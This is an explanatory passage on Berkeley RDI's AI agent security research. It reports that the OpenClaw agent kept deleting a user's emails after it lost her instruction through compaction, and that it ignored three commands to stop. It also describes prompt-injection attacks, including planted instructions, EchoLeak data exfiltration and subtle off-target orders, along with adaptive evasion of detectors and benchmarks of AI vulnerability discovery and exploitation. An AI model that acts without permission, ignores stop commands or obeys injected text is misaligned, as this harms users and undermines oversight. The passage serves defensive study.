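In their own tests of Progent, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. They report that on both benchmarks the agent did its users' tasks about as well with Progent as without it. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to prevent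 such attacks.

In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request for wider permissions. The researchers chose this to imitate a careless user, but it meant the solver check blocked nothing. The low attack success rates are therefore evidence that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies. Even without updates, the initial policy cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, attack success fell to zero. This assumes the reviewer would never let the agent send money without restricting who could receive it. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer wouldn't have been interrupted often.

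### Detectors and limits under adaptive attack

A detector acts earlier, trying to recognise injections in the text the agent reads. Song co-wrote DataSentinel (2025), a detector trained against an attacker who tries to evade it. This training accounts for adaptive attackers, but the detector still has to recognise malicious text in all its forms. When Shi and colleagues tested DataSentinel and two other detectors on AgentDojo, all three missed many injections and raised many false alarms. Shi and colleagues thought the detectors might work well on text similar to their training data but failed to generalise. The comparison isn't independent, since Song worked on both systems, and the attacks weren't adaptive.

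*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested ten defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The test didn't include DataSentinel, but other systems that filter text did badly. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% for fixed attacks to 33.4% for adaptive ones.

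Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against an agent protected by Progent, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. Five of the ten defences kept the fixed attack's success rate low on this model, and Progent was the only one of the five against which adapting the attack did not help.

The filters were much less effective when the user's request was vague. The adaptive attacks beat PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to something the agent would read, such as a to-do list. An injection can pass for ordinary content in the second case because the agent is supposed to act on what it reads. Progent kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, partly because it often limited the agent to read-only tools when the request was this vague.

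A smaller test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company building agent-security tools based on the same approach, and they acknowledge that their attack may have been weak. The disguise meant to fool the policy-writing model probably also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions.

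The tests disagree much more about usefulness than about security:

- In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points.
- In Narisetty and colleagues' tests, the share completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.
- On AgentPI, where the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way, it completed fewer than 30% of tasks even without an attack.

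Narisetty and colleagues used the same small model to write the policies, which probably explains some of this variation. The AgentPI result is more worrying because many real tasks depend on information the agent doesn't have at the start. An agent can look secure mainly because its policy is too strict to let it do those tasks.

### How robust are the models of late 2026?

Newer models are much better at ignoring well-known attacks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's standard injection worked on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. But an attacker can keep trying new text. According to Anthropic figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

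If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks consistently. That is still far too high for an agent that reads thousands of messages from strangers.

The goal of an attack also matters. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that were available in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most benchmarks plant an order unrelated to the user's request, such as one to change a password. The researchers also planted orders for something close to the request but wrong or harmful. If the user wanted a workshop announcement, for example, the planted order might be to change the starting time or add the organiser's private phone number.

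Every model was more vulnerable to these attacks than to the unrelated orders, both as an agent and in language tasks such as answering questions about a document. With three attempts per language task, attacks aimed at a wrong answer succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than the unrelated orders, depending on the model. Attacks aimed at a harmful result succeeded 1.7 to 17.3 points more often. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, followed the unrelated orders in only 3.2% of cases but gave the attacker's wrong answer in 36.7%.

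The attacks were the same for every model and didn't adapt, so a determined attacker could probably do better. On the other hand, the team ran the models with little or no reasoning, and the agents had no extra defences. A system such as Progent would have blocked some of the harmful actions, including deleting a code repository that the user had only wanted to mark as a favourite. It would have had more trouble with one of the banking attacks, which tries to make the agent set up a regular payment of 51 instead of 50 to the user's chosen recipient.

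## How did this research shape RDI's safety and security agenda?

In *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, a short talk to other researchers, Song (2023) used these results to argue that AI safety mechanisms in general have to hold up under attack. She said that in the history of computer security, attackers have always followed new technology closely and have sometimes led it. As AI controls more systems, attackers have more to gain from breaking it, and as it becomes more capable, they can do more harm by misusing it.

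Attackers don't exploit every weakness researchers find, especially when an easier attack exists. Knocking over a stop sign, for example, is easier than making stickers that cause a vision model to misread it. Attackers have more reason to target AI agents, because hijacking one can give them money or data that would otherwise be hard to reach. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026), a survey Song co-wrote, cites attacks that reached private code repositories and users' bank accounts.

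Song also said in 2023 that attacks had advanced quickly while defences had barely improved, and that no effective general defence existed. That still looks right, given how many published defences Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025. Progent does better partly because it doesn't try to make the model itself robust.

She ended by mentioning representation engineering, from work led by Dan Hendrycks, as a partial response. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as points in a space. They look for a direction in that space that separates, say, honest answers from dishonest ones. They can then estimate the model's honesty by measuring where a new answer's activations fall along that direction, and change the model's behavior by shifting its activations along it. But a detector that uses activations is a classifier,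 so it also has to withstand adaptive attacks.

### An agent that failed without an attacker

Song's argument supports protecting AI systems against misuse and hijacking, but it doesn't show that a model behaves well when nobody attacks it. A defence that worked on every possible input would in principle cover both cases, because an attacker could also choose ordinary inputs, but in practice testers look for particular failures. For example, a prompt-injection benchmark tests whether an agent obeys a planted order, so it wouldn't detect an agent that forgot what its user had told it.

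*Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI*, a 2026 slide deck by Song and Matt White of the Linux Foundation, opens with a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment and safety at Meta. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its user's computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier material to make room for more. Compaction dropped her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails. Her screenshot shows that she told it to stop three times in three minutes, but it carried on. She had to run to her computer to stop it. Ahmed (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *The world’s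 largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called the incident a "rookie mistake". Song and White write that she lost hundreds of emails, but neither Willison nor Ahmed gives that figure.

Song and White call the agent a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its special permissions. The term doesn't quite fit, because nobody tricked this agent. Still, a Progent rule requiring approval for every deletion would probably have helped. Progent enforces its rules outside the model, so the rule would have survived compaction. Such a rule works whether the cause is an attacker or a lost instruction, though it wouldn't have helped if Yue had approved the deletions and the agent had then picked the wrong emails.

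### Mapping the risks of agents

Kim and colleagues made the general concern about attackers more specific by identifying where agents are vulnerable. They reviewed 128 papers and other documents from 2023 to October 2025, of which 51 presented attacks and 60 presented defences. They describe an agent's design along seven dimensions, each ranging from least to most flexible.

| Dimension | Least flexible | Most flexible | Main effect of more flexibility |
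|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No outside data | Any outside data | More ways in for an attacker |
| Memory | None | Kept between sessions | More ways in |
| Tools | None | Any tool, including other companies' | More ways in |
| Workflow | Simple chatbot | Model decides the steps | Model is easier to misdirect |
| Access | No sensitive data | Any sensitive data | Greater harm |
| Actions | Replies only | Looks things up and changes things | Greater harm |
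| User interface | Text only | Interactive web elements | Greater harm |

They also identify six attack vectors, which depend on the attacker's access. An outsider can use indirect prompt injection, supply false data such as payment details, or tamper with a tool or its description. Someone who controls part of the user's input can add instructions there. An attacker with access to the agent's internals can plant a hidden trigger in the model or corrupt the agent's memory.

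The EchoLeak attack shows how the dimensions combine. It begins with a malicious document in a company email. The agent retrieves the document while looking for relevant material, and private data then flows to the attacker's server without the user doing anything. The attack works only if the agent can read outside material, access private data and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent the leak but also make the agent less useful.

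Kim and colleagues conclude from the literature that there is generally a trade-off between flexibility and security. They didn't measure it, but the low task completion with Progent on AgentPI gives some idea of how much security can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Song and White draw the practical rule that an agent should have only as much flexibility as its task requires, which extends least privilege from permissions to the whole design.

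### Layers of defence

Song and White recommend four layers of defence:

- Input checks treat everything from outside as untrusted and try to filter out injected instructions.
- Model-level defences include safety training, and training the model to rank its developer's instructions above its user's, and both above any text it retrieves.
- Policy enforcement limits which actions the agent can take, as Progent does, and requires human approval for risky or irreversible ones.
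- Monitoring keeps a record of every tool call, looks for unusual behaviour and provides a way to shut the agent down.

Yue's case involved no malicious input to filter, and the model no longer had the instruction it was supposed to follow. Policy enforcement could have prevented the deletions, and a working shutdown control could have limited them.

Combining weak defences doesn't guarantee a strong one, as He and colleagues showed in 2017 when they broke combinations of defences against adversarial images. Layers help more when they have different weaknesses. If two layers each stop 90% of attacks, only 1% get past both when the layers fail independently, but 10% do when the same attacks beat both. Input filters and model training both rely on recognising hostile text, so they could easily share weaknesses. A rule about who may receive money doesn't need to recognise hostile text, so it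 has a better chance of stopping what the other layers miss.

Kim and colleagues point out that layers can also undermine one another, for example if an input filter removes safety instructions that a later check relies on. They examined six open-source agents, three for coding and three for browsing the web. All six had at least some monitoring and output checks. Only the coding agents asked a person to approve certain actions. Two of the six separated privileges between components, and none tracked how untrusted data moved through the system.

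### Provably secure code

Song's longer-term aim is software that is secure by design. In formal verification, a programmer states a property precisely, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and a computer checks a proof that the code has that property for every possible input. This is attractive after years of research on adversarial examples, because an attacker can't find an input that violates the proven property. Progent's solver check on policy changes is a small example.

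Writing such proofs by hand is slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took tens of person-years. Song hopes AI can do much of the work. Song and White report that on Verina, a benchmark her group helped create, the success rate for generating proofs rose from 3.6% in early tests to 96.8% with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic.

Their slides also state that no attack, however sophisticated, can overcome a mathematical proof. That is true only of the property proved, and only if the proof's assumptions hold. A bank could prove that its software pays only people on an approved list, but the proof wouldn't show that an agent had chosen the right person from the list. Kim and colleagues add that language models are probabilistic and that researchers haven't yet specified many of the security properties agents should have. For now, proofs can secure the software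 around a model much more easily than the model's own decisions.

### AI as the attacker

RDI also studies what attackers can do with AI. In a November 2025 talk, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025), Song described her team's review of hundreds of articles on how AI affects each stage of attack and defence. The team predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Many capabilities help both sides, since a tool that finds flaws for developers to fix can find the same flaws for a criminal. But an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all and get the fixes installed. Song cited an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to install fixes.

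The team also asked AI and security experts to rate the future balance from 0, where only attackers benefit from AI, to 100, where only defenders do. The average was 34 for two years ahead, 44 for five and 50 for ten. Opinions varied widely, and about 29% of respondents expected defenders to have the advantage in two years. In a February 2025 talk, *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security*, Song (2025) explained the asymmetry and then invited people to take part in the survey, so some respondents may have heard the team's reasoning first.

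Early evidence is more favourable to defenders than that average. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large US technology firms that had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These firms more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so more flaws were repaired. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The firms were also rich and got the model before most attackers could, so their results are a poor guide to how hospitals will fare.

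RDI's benchmarks measure the capabilities behind these predictions. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent gets a description of a vulnerability and the project's code, and has to write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. Song and White give success rates of 18% for Claude Sonnet 4, 29% for Sonnet 4.5 and 65% for Opus 4.6. The security company TrendAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 84.5% by August 2026, and that TrendAI's own system was more than 12 points ahead.

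These scores depend partly on how many attempts an agent gets. Song reported that Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from about 28% with one attempt to nearly 67% with thirty. The agents also found about 35 previously unreported flaws, often for a few dollars each.

CyberGym gives the agent information about what to look for. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as Progent, removes that help. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, with a median of more than 600,000 lines of code. In the end-to-end test, the agent has to find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program, and fix the code so that the crash disappears and the project's own tests still pass. In the patch-only test, it starts with the crashing input and a log of the crash.

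Each run had a limit of 90 minutes and, except in the last row, $10. The team tested the first two models on an earlier set of 615 tasks.

| Model | Patch-only | End-to-end, any flaw | End-to-end, the listed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
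| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Finding flaws used to be the main obstacle, but newer models have overcome much of it. In their slides, Song and White still reassure defenders that they have time, because agents detected only 5% of vulnerabilities on BountyBench, an earlier benchmark that consists mostly of web applications. The results above make that reassurance hard to rely on, although CyberGym-E2E covers a different kind of flaw. It tests for memory errors in C and C++ programs, which are easy to confirm because they cause a crash.

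The patching scores are probably somewhat too high. Shi and colleagues found that a few of the patches counted as successful only blocked the crash and left the underlying defect in place, so they advise developers to review the patches before using them.

Triggering a crash is also easier than carrying out a real attack. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks from a team led by Berkeley RDI (2026), tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (about 13%). That November, Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reported that the newer model had scored 48.5%.

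The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out complete attacks on a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, although the testers hadn't deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may not do the same. The results still make Song's 2023 conclusion more pressing, because those safeguards now have to keep users from misusing a model that can break into a fairly well-defended network.

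RDI brings its benchmarks together in the Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory, which Song had announced by November 2025. AI companies use some of these benchmarks. Anthropic, for example, included CyberGym in its safety documentation for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also supported the work on ExploitGym, which ranks their models.

### Where the agenda came from

RDI's early public work focused on decentralization. Its 2023 summit on decentralization and AI drew more than 1,000 people to Berkeley, according to Berkeley RDI's *The 3rd Annual Summit on Decentralization and AI* (2025). That document still gives RDI's mission as advancing decentralization and supporting a "responsible digital economy", and lists the finance scholar Christine Parlour as Song's co-director. The early work also touched on AI safety, as an early summit programme on cryptoevents.global included decentralized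 approaches to AI governance and alignment.

Agents and security have since become much more prominent. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) said the center expected more than 5,000 people at its August 2026 summit on AI agents, up from about 2,000 the year before. Song has also promoted an online course in her talks.

The search for the worst input, which began with images, carried over directly to RDI's agenda for agents. Song and White now recommend automated attack tools such as AgentVigil for testing agents. Bo Li, who co-wrote the stop-sign paper and DecodingTrust, also co-wrote the survey of agent security, and Song used both earlier projects as evidence in her 2023 talk.

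Research on adversarial examples seems to have given RDI its main argument for security and many of its testing methods, but most of the center's proposed defences come from software security and formal verification. Least privilege and layered defence are old principles of computer security. Song's group was working on machine-generated proofs by 2019, when it published GamePad, and she traces the group's work on AI and software flaws to earlier research that used deep learning to analyse compiled programs. It is harder to say how much the adversarial research caused RDI's turn towards agents, because much of the AI field turned to agents at the same time.
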